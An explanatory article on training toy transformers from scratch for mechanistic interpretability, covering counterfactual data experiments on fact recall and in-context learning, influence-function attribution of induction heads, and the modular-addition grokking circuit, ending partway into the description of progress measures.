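# Training Toy Models from Scratch in Interpretability Research: Reasons and Trade-offs

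## What a toy model is, and what training from scratch means

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Nobody wrote the procedures that a system such as ChatGPT or Claude follows. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that developers only have to design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. A researcher looking for such a mechanism can study a large model that a company or laboratory has already trained, or train a network for the purpose, usually a much smaller one, on data the researcher selected or generated. A toy model is a network deliberately made simple in size, architecture or task so that researchers can study it closely.

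### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations that uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Once training ends, the weights stay the same for every input. The network combines each input with the weights, layer after layer, producing intermediate numbers called activations, which vary with the input. Unlike biologists studying a brain, researchers can read and overwrite any of the weights and activations.

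A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic training task is to predict the next one. Given "The capital of France is", the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over millions to trillions of tokens. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless, and the network learns everything it can do through this process.

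### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the parts of this architecture in a way that interpretability researchers still use.

The embedding is a table that turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. In small models the list may have hundreds of entries, in large ones tens of thousands. From there on, the vector at each position in the text acts as a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the running total and adds the result back in. If h is the total on entering a layer, the layer performs two additions (leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalization):

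h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The next layer starts from h″. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the total into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Since every component only adds to the stream, the final total is the embedding plus every component's output, and a researcher can examine each contribution separately.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then copies a transformed version of their vectors. Elhage and colleagues showed that one product of matrices determines where a head copies from, and another determines what it copies. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, such as setting negative values to zero, and multiplies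 by a second matrix. The entries between the two matrix multiplications are the neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

### What interpretability asks of these parts

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps. A researcher takes the network apart (decomposition), forms a hypothesis about what each part does (description), and tests the hypothesis (validation).

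Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several seemingly unrelated inputs. Researchers therefore look for features instead of treating each neuron as a separate part. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, for example that a passage is in French. The exact definition is unsettled. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats features as the fundamental units of a network and identifies them with directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts any geometric structure in the activations as a feature, not only a direction, if it predicts a concept and has a causal effect on the behaviour associated with that concept.

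In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This would explain why neurons are polysemantic, although Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. Sparse autoencoders build on the same idea. They are separate networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

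A circuit is a set of connected parts, whether heads, MLP layers or features, that together carry out an identifiable computation. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers use ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the computation and seeing what changes. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, some of the activations from the prompt about France are overwritten with those from "The capital of Italy is" to see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, the overwritten part helps determine which country's capital the model gives. The test gives no information about whatever the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

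### Three ways of being a toy

A model can be a toy because it has few parameters, because its architecture lacks some of the usual parts, or because its task is artificial. Researchers often combine these simplifications, but each can be made without the others.

Interpretability researchers often work with toy language models, which are small transformers of one to four layers trained, like large models, on ordinary text. *Tiny language models* (2025), from a group at Bar-Ilan University, examines how closely tiny models behave like large ones. It found that pretraining (a first round of training on general text) clearly improved tiny models' performance on classification tasks. The improvement was greater when the pretraining dataset was larger and when it shared more tokens with the classification data. Tiny models therefore resemble large ones in how pretraining affects their performance,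 but these results don't show whether their internal computations are also similar.

Elhage and colleagues went further and removed parts of the architecture. Their toy transformers had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, and no MLP layers. They also left out biases (constant terms) and ignored layer normalization. They considered these changes minor because neighbouring weights can absorb most of the effect, but they called dropping the MLP layers a very dramatic simplification. They wanted to study attention heads in isolation, and they had made much less progress with MLP layers, a gap they called a major weakness of the work.

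The benefit of stripping is easiest to see in the extreme case. A transformer with no layers embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so the whole model is a single matrix product. It can only predict the next token from the current one, and the best it can do is approximate how often each token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack". With one attention-only layer, the model's equation expands into a sum of separate paths. One is the same direct path, and each attention head adds another that adjusts the probability of the next token based on the current token and an earlier one. Elhage and colleagues could read these adjustments off the weights as tables, which an MLP layer would have complicated by adding a nonlinear function.

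With an artificial task, the researcher writes down a rule, generates examples that follow it and trains the network only on those examples. The best-known case is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock.

A network can have very few parameters and still be hard to analyze. In its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability team reported training networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Networks with no hidden layer were fairly straightforward to analyze, with different pixels counting for or against each digit. Adding one hidden layer made the neurons look inscrutable, and the researchers eventually moved on to language models. They suspected that, more generally, the field has had little success with MLP layers in small networks that perform real tasks. Handwritten digits are probably difficult partly because, unlike sums,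 they come with no rule from which a researcher could guess what the neurons should be doing.

### Small models and models trained from scratch

Training from scratch means starting from random weights, so that everything the model learns comes from data the researcher supplies. A model of any size can be trained this way. A researcher can instead download a small model, such as a one-layer transformer, but then someone else has already chosen its training text, how that text is split into tokens, and the seed, which is the number that fixes the training run's random choices.

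A model can also be trained from scratch without being a toy. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026), an interpretability study, trained its own models at two sizes, roughly 203 million parameters in 12 layers and 1.3 billion in 24 layers, along with conventional transformers of about the same sizes for comparison. These are small next to frontier models, but a 24-layer language model is not a toy in the sense Elhage and colleagues had in mind. The companies that build frontier models also train them from scratch, on data they choose themselves.

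*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) includes both situations. For one set of experiments, the researchers took TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, and counted each word, number or punctuation mark as a token. They discarded every story that contained a token outside the 3,000 most common, and trained on 65,536 of the remaining stories, each cut to 201 tokens. They therefore controlled all of the training text, about 13 million tokens. For another set, they used Pythia, an open suite of language models that others had trained, and ran the analysis on 100,000 samples of web text. They chose the text for this analysis but had no control over the text Pythia was trained on.

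### Knowing the data, the function or the mechanism

The main attraction of training one's own model is ground truth, an answer the researcher knows independently of the interpretability method. Ground truth can refer to the data the model saw, the function it should compute, or the mechanism it uses to compute that function. Papers do not always distinguish these, and knowing one is not enough to know the others.

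Researchers can search the TinyStories model's entire training set for a given phrase, but they have no table of correct outputs. Many words are acceptable after "The dog ran to the", and the data do not determine the right prediction for a sentence that appears in none of the stories. Searching the stories also does not show which heads and neurons produce the prediction.

Researchers who study how networks learn group operations often know the function but not the mechanism. A group operation is a rule for combining two elements of a set into a third, as one shuffle of a pack of cards followed by another amounts to a third shuffle. Researchers can write out the correct answer for every input before training begins, yet Barez and colleagues recount three successive explanations of how networks solve such tasks. Chughtai and colleagues proposed one in 2023, based on representation theory,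 which describes the elements of a group as matrices. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered an alternative based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. In 2025 Wu and colleagues found both accounts incomplete and proposed a broader one that covers both. Knowing the function also doesn't reveal which data a network was trained on, since two networks can learn the full table of answers from different portions of it.

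People can be certain of a network's mechanism when they write the weights themselves, either by hand or by compiling a short program into them. Sharkey and colleagues describe both practices as ways to check interpretability tools. A network built this way has no training data. If the programmer made a mistake, researchers can tell from the weights what the network computes, but not what the programmer intended. Training might also never have produced the same mechanism.

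Someone who trains a network on sums knows for certain what function it was trained to compute, and also knows the data if they saved a copy of the training set. They still have to discover how the network computes the sums, and the published account of that mechanism may turn out to be wrong.

### Control against fidelity and cost

The researcher gains control and known answers but accepts a fidelity gap, meaning differences between a toy model and a large model that could make a finding hold in the toy and fail in the large one. For example, researchers cannot learn how MLP layers work from the attention-only transformers, which have none. Sharkey and colleagues worry that a focus on small toy models will encourage research and methods that fail to generalise to the settings that matter for safety. Elhage and colleagues were more hopeful about their own case, and said that their framework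 remained at least partly relevant to much larger models. The size of the gap probably depends on the finding, so researchers have to check each one separately.

A researcher could narrow the gap by training a larger, more realistic model, but this quickly becomes expensive. The experiments in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* ran on four data-centre GPUs, though the researchers note that less computing power would have been enough. Pretraining a large language model, by contrast, is feasible only for a few dominant companies, according to *Tiny language models*.

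Sharkey and colleagues list what they would want from a standard network for the whole field to study. It should be open source, cheap and easy to use, and representative of a broad range of systems. Its training should be replicable from open data, and it should exist in several copies trained with different seeds. In January 2025, they found that researchers had mostly worked with networks that met only some of these criteria. A small network is cheaper to use and to train with several seeds, but a large one tends to be more representative. Anyone who trains a model from scratch can know what went into it and what it ought to do, but must decide how much realism to give up and how much to pay for.

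## What knowing the training data makes possible

Researchers can often describe what a mechanism in a model does but not why training produced it. The training data is part of the explanation. How much researchers can learn from it depends on whether they can only read the data, can also change it, or wrote the process that generates it.

### Available, controlled and generated data

When researchers can read a model's training data, they can search it to find out whether the model was trained on a given sentence. Pythia's developers, for instance, released the training text and the order in which the models went through it. Such a search is useful when a correct answer might simply be memorised. If it finds the sentence, the model was trained on it. If it finds nothing, the model may still have been trained on the same thing in other words. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li,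 2023) gives the example of deleting the question "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" from a collection of web text. The collection could still contain a question about the city where he grew up, or a French or ungrammatical version of the original, and no filter is certain to catch them all.

Data is controlled when researchers choose what goes into it and train the model themselves. They can then leave something out, retrain, and see whether the model still learns a given ability. Searching a corpus can't show this, because even if it contains a thousand examples of a grammatical construction, the model may have been able to learn the construction without them.

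When researchers write the program that generates their training data, they know the probabilities behind the text as well as the text itself. They can change one probability, such as how often a name recurs within a document, while keeping the others fixed. This lets them investigate which property of the source caused a mechanism to form. In web text, such properties vary together. A famous person appears in more documents than an obscure one, but also in more varied wordings and in more questions and answers.

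### The counterfactual experiment

To find out what a model would have learned from different data, researchers have to train at least two models. The experiment goes as follows:

1. Choose one property of the data, and decide how to measure the outcome, for example as accuracy on a test or as the strength of an attention pattern.
2. Build two datasets that differ in this property and, as far as possible, in nothing else. If one dataset loses some sentences, the other should lose the same number of randomly chosen ones, because otherwise the two also differ in size.
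3. Train one model on each dataset, with the same architecture, the same initial weights and the same number of training steps.
4. Measure the outcome in both models.
5. Repeat all of this with new seeds, and check whether the difference between the datasets is large compared with the variation between seeds.

The last step is necessary because two networks trained on identical data can still turn out differently because of their random seeds. With a single pair of models, nobody can tell whether the data or the seed made the difference. Each pair gives a difference δ = m_A − m_B, where m_A and m_B are the measurements from its two models. A common summary is Cohen's d, the average δ across pairs divided by the standard deviation of δ. A d of 2 means the average difference is twice as large as the typical variation between pairs.

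Researchers can't make this comparison with a single pretrained model, because it has only one training history. They can ablate an attention head to learn what it contributes, but the rest of the model was still trained on the same text. Training the model further adds data to its history but doesn't remove any. Researchers can also compare facts that appear often in the corpus with facts that appear rarely, though these usually differ in other ways too. Influence functions are a partial substitute, using the model's gradients to estimate how a result would change if a training example had counted for more or less. This avoids a second training run, but researchers have to check whether the estimate is reliable.

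### When a model can retrieve the facts it has memorised

Allen-Zhu and Li used generated data to study how models recall facts. A model that correctly names Lincoln's birthplace may have extracted it from a biography or memorised the answer to the same question in its training text. To distinguish these possibilities, they invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A program drew the names and attributes at random and independently, except that the city of work was always where the employer had its headquarters. The program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, with one sentence per attribute, and picked each sentence from about 50 templates.

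They trained a transformer with 124 million parameters from scratch on the biographies of all 100,000 people. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it with questions about the other half. Its training data thus included a biography of everyone in the test but no questions about them, which nobody could be sure of with web text.

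With one biography per person, the model learned the text almost perfectly. It predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy when given the preceding part of the biography. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, and much of that came from birth dates, which always appeared directly after the name. More repetition and a larger model did not help. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after training on each biography 1,350 times.

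What helped was variety. Allen-Zhu and Li kept the architecture and training settings the same and changed only the biographies:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about people in the test |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five with the same sentences, each in a random order | 70% |
| Five with different wording, in a fixed order | 41% |
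| Five with different wording, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, they used probes to predict the person's employer from the model's last layer at several points in the biography. In the model that had seen one biography per person, the probe was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently tied the employer to all the text before it, such as the birth date and the university, so a question containing only the person's name was not enough to retrieve it. In the model that had seen five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had mentioned any of them.

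Allen-Zhu and Li also ran probes on the name alone for every version of the training data, and the probes' accuracy closely followed the accuracy on questions. This comparison matters because a probe can find information that the model does not use. The match suggests that where the model stores a fact determines whether fine-tuning can make it retrievable.

In another comparison, the researchers left the biographies of the tested people unchanged and added 100,000 other people, called celebrities, with five varied biographies each. They fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text instead did not have this effect. Someone with only a pretrained model could have read everything in the corpus about a person and still missed the cause, because the relevant text was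 about other people.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tried mixing the questions about half of the people into the initial training instead of saving them for later. The model then answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. It learned the answers to the training questions first and only later connected them with the biographies, a pattern the researchers compare to studying for a test. The failure in the first experiment therefore depended on the order of training, and a model can sometimes use a fact it has read in only one form.

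### Which data produce in-context learning

The same kind of experiment can show where a general ability comes from. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. Language models acquire it although neither their architecture nor their training objective is explicitly designed to produce it. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) suspected that certain statistical properties of language were responsible, and varied these one at a time in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*.

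Chan and colleagues worked with images instead of text. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence showed eight drawings, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth drawing whose label the model had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could succeed by memorising the labels, which Chan and colleagues call in-weights learning. In some sequences, which they call bursty, the ninth drawing's character had already appeared three times among the eight examples, so the model could also succeed by copying the label from those examples.

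After training, they tested for the two strategies separately. For in-context learning, they showed the model two characters it had never seen, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. The model could get the right label only from the examples in the sequence, and guessing would be right half the time. For in-weights learning, they asked the model to label a character it had seen in training but that did not appear among the examples.

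As the share of bursty sequences in the training data rose, the models became better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning. Increasing the number of characters had a similar effect. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600. Rotating and mirroring the drawings to obtain 12,800 characters improved it further. Some characters look the same after rotation, so the same shape sometimes appeared under several labels. This may have contributed to the improvement, because giving each character several possible labels also strengthened in-context learning when Chan and colleagues tested it separately. Using varied drawings of a character instead of a single image strengthened it too. Each of these changes made memorising labels less useful or more difficult.

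Large language models can do both, remembering common facts and learning from the prompt. In these experiments, the models only managed both once some characters became much more common than others. Chan and colleagues drew the characters from a Zipfian distribution, in which the probability of the character with popularity rank x is

p(x) ∝ 1 / x^α

With α = 0, all characters are equally common, and the models learned only in context. At high values of α, a few characters dominate, and the models memorised them and lost the ability to learn from context. Around α = 1, the models both memorised characters and learned in context. Word frequencies in natural languages follow the same kind of distribution, with an exponent of about 1. The match is suggestive, but Chan and colleagues note that the best value may differ under another training regime.

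The architecture also mattered. They trained recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one element at a time, on the same sequences. None of these networks learned in context at better than chance in a search over many training settings. Burstiness and a large number of rare characters therefore lead to in-context learning in transformers, but not in every network.

Chan and colleagues ran most conditions with three or five seeds, and the trends are consistent. It is less certain how far these trends apply to language, because the models predicted only the final label of each sequence, while a language model predicts every token. The researchers left experiments with symbols and next-token prediction for future work.

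### Several mechanisms from one synthetic source

Chan and colleagues measured their models' abilities but not the mechanisms behind them. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) looked inside models for three phenomena that researchers have found in many language models. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head attends to the token after the first "A" and raises the probability of "B". Function vectors are activations that summarise the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. Copying such a vector into the model while it processes another prompt can make it perform the same task there. The Hydra effect is a form of self-repair in which later parts of the network compensate for a part that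 researchers have ablated.

Rohweder and colleagues propose that all three arise because language has hierarchical structure. They tested this with two artificial sources. In the hierarchical one, each sequence has 128 tokens in 16 segments, and two kinds of hidden variable determine which tokens are likely. One has four possible values and applies to the whole sequence, roughly like the topic of a document. The other has 16 possible values and changes from segment to segment, like the topic of a paragraph. Most tokens depend only on the segment's variable, but the last token in each segment depends on both, so a model has to combine evidence from the current segment and earlier ones to predict it well. The flat source has the same segments and vocabulary, but the last token depends only on the segment's variable, with probabilities averaged over the four values of the sequence-wide variable.

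The researchers trained ten pairs of six-layer transformers, using the same seed for both models in each pair. Induction heads, function vectors and compensation for ablated heads appeared in the models trained on the hierarchical source and were almost absent from the others. The differences had Cohen's d values from 1.82 to 4.46 and remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. When the researchers ablated whole layers instead of single heads, the evidence for compensation was weaker and was not significant after the correction.

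The experiment does not quite support Rohweder and colleagues' conclusion that hierarchy is absolutely necessary for these phenomena. In the flat source, earlier segments contain no information about the current one, so a model gains nothing by looking back at them. A fairer test would use a source without hierarchy where looking back still helped, such as one that repeats random strings. This would show whether hierarchy is needed or whether any useful long-range connection would be enough.

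A second experiment used larger models, with 17 million parameters and 10 billion tokens of training data. Some were trained on text from a grammar that builds documents out of sections, paragraphs and sentences, and gives each document its own set of frequently used words. Others were trained on text from an n-gram process, in which the next token depends only on the few tokens before it. The grammar-trained models developed induction heads, function vectors and the Hydra effect, while the n-gram models developed none of them. Rohweder and colleagues also examined OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters that others had trained on natural text. Induction heads appeared suddenly in the grammar-trained models after about 6,000 training steps, and their development resembled that in OLMo-1B. To save computing power, the researchers did not look for function vectors in OLMo-1B,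 so the comparison with natural text covers only induction heads and the Hydra effect.

The grammar and the n-gram process differ in more than hierarchy. The grammar draws its words with a Zipf exponent of 1.0. The n-gram process uses exponents centred on 2.0 and never below 1.2, which makes its text much more repetitive. Its formula also ranks the tokens in the same order after every context and varies only how steeply their probabilities fall, so the preceding tokens are little help in predicting the next one. The toy experiment is better controlled than the larger one, which mainly shows that an artificial grammar can be enough to produce mechanisms known from real language models.

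### What if the author left something out?

Synthetic data contains only the structure that its author thought of. An experiment with such data can show that a property of the data is sufficient to produce a mechanism, but a model trained on web text may develop the same mechanism because of a property that the synthetic data lacks.

The two studies of in-context learning and its mechanisms may offer overlapping explanations. Chan and colleagues built burstiness into their data and found that it mattered, and Rohweder and colleagues did the same with hierarchy. But in both of the hierarchical sources, some tokens are more common in one sequence or document than in another, so they tend to recur in clusters, which is close to what Chan and colleagues mean by burstiness. Neither study can show how much each property contributes in natural text, which has both properties and many others.

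Researchers who work with synthetic data have replies to the concern that it is too simple. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted the invented biographies for their experiments in *How do language models learn facts?*, mainly because, according to earlier studies, small models trained on them store and use knowledge in much the same way as large language models. If the mechanism is the same, the simplicity of the data matters less. This argument requires a large model for comparison, and it covers only the mechanisms that someone has compared.

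Another reply is to make the data less tidy. Allen-Zhu and Li used Llama, a language model from Meta, to write a second set of biographies from the same facts. Llama varied the phrasing and added details, such as a husband and three children for one invented executive. The researchers used a larger model for these texts, with 302 million parameters, and the main results still held. Adding celebrities, for example, raised accuracy on the other people from 10.0% to 76.3%. The style of the biographies no longer came from templates, but each biography still had to mention the same six attributes. Using Llama also meant that the researchers no longer knew the probabilities behind each sentence.

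The most direct way to test whether a model needs certain examples is to remove them from naturally occurring text and train a new model on the rest. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) applies this test to the English construction in "a lovely three weeks", where an adjective and a number stand between the singular article "a" and a plural noun. The construction breaks the usual rules and is rare in ordinary text. A language model that handles it correctly might have memorised examples or worked it out from something else. Misra and Mahowald removed the construction from a modest training corpus and trained new models on what remained. They found that the models still learned it, with the help of related constructions elsewhere in the text.

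Someone who could only search a corpus could not have made this finding. They would find a few examples of the construction and naturally assume that the model had learned from them. Misra and Mahowald call their method "controlled rearing", after experiments in which biologists raise animals without a particular experience. Their text has all the irregularity of real English, including features they had not thought of. But they had to decide which constructions might be related and worth removing, so a cause that never occurred to them could remain in the corpus. Removal also has the weakness that Allen-Zhu and Li pointed out, which is that any examples the search misses stay in the training data.

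### Tracing an attention head back to its training text

Influence functions help with the choice of what to remove, because they rank the training examples without a prior guess about which ones matter. They start from the assumption that training has found the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ) over N training examples. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. Now suppose that one example z counts slightly more than the others, by an amount ε. The best weights shift a little, to a point θ_ε where the slope of the new total is zero:

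∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

Here L(z, θ) is the loss on the single example and ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight. For a small ε, the shift is approximately

θ_ε − θ̂ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The weights move in the direction that reduces the loss on z, and they move further where the loss is flat than where it curves steeply. To find the effect on some quantity f that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a test sentence, one multiplies by the gradient of f and divides by ε:

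influence of z on f = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive value means that giving z more weight would increase f. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the formula also estimates what the model would be like without it.

The calculation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, but neural networks may not meet these conditions. The Hessian is also far too large to compute exactly. A single layer that maps 512 numbers to 512 others has 262,144 weights, so its Hessian has almost 69 billion entries (262,144 squared). Researchers therefore use approximations, and an influence score is best treated as a prediction to be tested.

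Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, made such predictions about attention heads and tested them by retraining. They used the four smallest Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and followed the original architecture, data order and seeds. They let f measure how strongly one head acts as an induction head on artificial repeated sequences, instead of the loss on a test sentence, and considered only that head's weights. They scored roughly 800,000 to 1.2 million training samples from the early period in which the head forms. The weights are still changing quickly in this period, so the assumption of a minimum is especially doubtful and the retraining matters more.

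For the test, they selected the highest-scoring samples, about a tenth of the total. In some runs they prevented these samples from changing the weights, which amounts to deleting them, and in others they inserted extra copies. Deleting the samples delayed or weakened the formation of induction heads, and duplicating them sped it up. Doing the same to randomly chosen samples had almost no effect. They found similar results for heads that attend to the previous token.

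Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code, database rows, and meaningless strings of characters. This makes sense for heads that continue repeated patterns, although few people would have thought to look for the origin of a useful mechanism in such data. To test whether repetition alone explained the effect, Chen and colleagues built a comparison set that matched the selected samples in their repeated pairs and triples of tokens, among other things. The samples selected by influence score still had a stronger effect.

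None of the interventions stopped the heads from forming. The models eventually reached similar induction scores with or without the influential samples, and the score kept rising even when the researchers blocked 95% of the samples during the critical period. The selected samples therefore affect how fast induction heads develop, but the models develop them because of the training text as a whole. Misra and Mahowald's models also learned without the most obvious examples.

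Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning, as the improvement in prediction between the beginning of a text and its 500th token. It rose and fell with the induction heads, and they regard this as causal evidence that the heads support it. The experiment shows that changing the data changed both. It is weaker evidence that the heads caused the change in in-context learning, because repetitive text might improve in-context learning in another way, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two could have hidden common causes.

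They also computed influence scores for two larger models, OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, but lacked the resources to retrain them. The highest-ranked samples again showed recognisable patterns. Without retraining, however, the scores remain untested predictions of how removing those samples would affect the models.

In a final experiment, Chen and colleagues used natural text to create synthetic data. They gave the 2,000 samples most influential for the 14-million-parameter model to a large language model, DeepSeek-V3, which described their patterns and wrote programs to generate similar text. Adding this text to the training data raised the induction scores of all four Pythia models by about 10% to 16%. The structure in the synthetic data thus came from real text selected by measured influence, rather than from a researcher's ideas.

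In the smallest model, the generated text worked better than the natural samples when the researchers inserted up to 50,000 examples, but worse when they inserted 100,000. Chen and colleagues suspect that the programs had a limited number of patterns and began to repeat them, whereas the natural samples, though noisier, had more varied words and sentence structures.

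## What knowing the task reveals, and what it leaves open

In an artificial task, researchers know the correct output for every input, so they also have some idea of what intermediate quantities to look for inside the network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition and worked out the algorithm the networks had learned.

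### Modular addition and grokking

In addition modulo 113, sums wrap around to 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and an equals sign, and has to predict the answer c. Each input ranges from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained their main model on 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest.

The model was a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. It had about 227,000 weights, so it took very little compute to train. The researchers used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights that don't help reduce the loss fade.

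The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest, which means it had memorised its examples. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump from memorisation to generalisation "grokking". Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on several algorithmic tasks.

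### Addition as rotation

The network learned to represent numbers as angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, and w = 2πk/113, the embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle at the angle wa. Adding b rotates this point further by the angle wb. Adding an extra 113 rotates it by k full turns, which leaves it where it was, so the sums wrap around correctly without a separate step.

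To find the coordinates of the rotated point, the network has to multiply waves in a by waves in b:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Unlike a matrix, which only multiplies each input by fixed weights, an attention head can multiply two inputs together. The amount of attention on a position depends on the input, and the head multiplies this amount by the vector it copies. In two of the four heads, both factors were waves of the same frequency, so their product contained terms such as cos(wa) cos(wb). The other two heads mostly made the embeddings larger. The MLP finished calculating the two sums above.

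The network then scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. For example, with 100 + 20 and c = 7, a + b − c is 113, which again corresponds to k full turns, so the cosine is 1.

### Why the network needs several frequencies

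A single frequency barely separates the right answer from the best wrong one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 corresponds to 14 × 8 / 113 = 112/113 of a full turn, which has a cosine of 0.998. Because 113 is prime, every other frequency also has some wrong answer that lands 1/113 of a turn away from the right one and scores 0.998. The network could amplify this gap with very large weights, but weight decay penalizes them.

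The wrong answer that comes closest is a different one at each frequency, however, so adding up several waves separates the answers much better. The main model used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all counted equally, the scores would be as follows:

| Frequency k | Right answer | Wrong by 8 | Wrong by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
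| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than the one off by 16, so the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one grows from about 0.002 to 2.41. The trained network weights the frequencies somewhat unequally, but its waves still reinforce each other at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

### Checking the account against the network

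Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of 113 values as a sum of waves. An arbitrary table of numbers would need all 56 possible frequencies. The embedding had noticeable components at only six, and later parts of the network used five of these.

They also looked for the trigonometric identities in the MLP. In the combination of neurons that should represent cos(w(a+b)) for k = 14, the two largest terms were 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) and −43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb). The identity requires coefficients of opposite sign and equal size, and these have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores for all answers across all pairs.

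To find out whether the network relied on these waves, the researchers changed parts of the trained model and measured its loss again:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted wave formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the output scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten MLP directions for the key frequencies | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
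| Remove these ten directions | 5.27 |

The five frequencies have ten directions in total, one for each cosine and one for each sine. Removing all ten raises the network's loss above 4.73, the loss from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping only these ten makes the network perform slightly better than when it is intact, so whatever else is in the MLP is apparently noise left over from training. This is strong evidence for the account, although a single-frequency formula did not fit 79 of the 512 neurons well.

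Four other networks, trained with different seeds, learned the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies. Anyone who knew the algorithm could have predicted that a new network would have key frequencies, but not which ones.

### The circuit forms before accuracy rises

Knowing the mechanism let Nanda and colleagues define two measures that track its development through training. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its output scores, and it falls as the general algorithm improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. It is low while the network can rely on memorized answers, and rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

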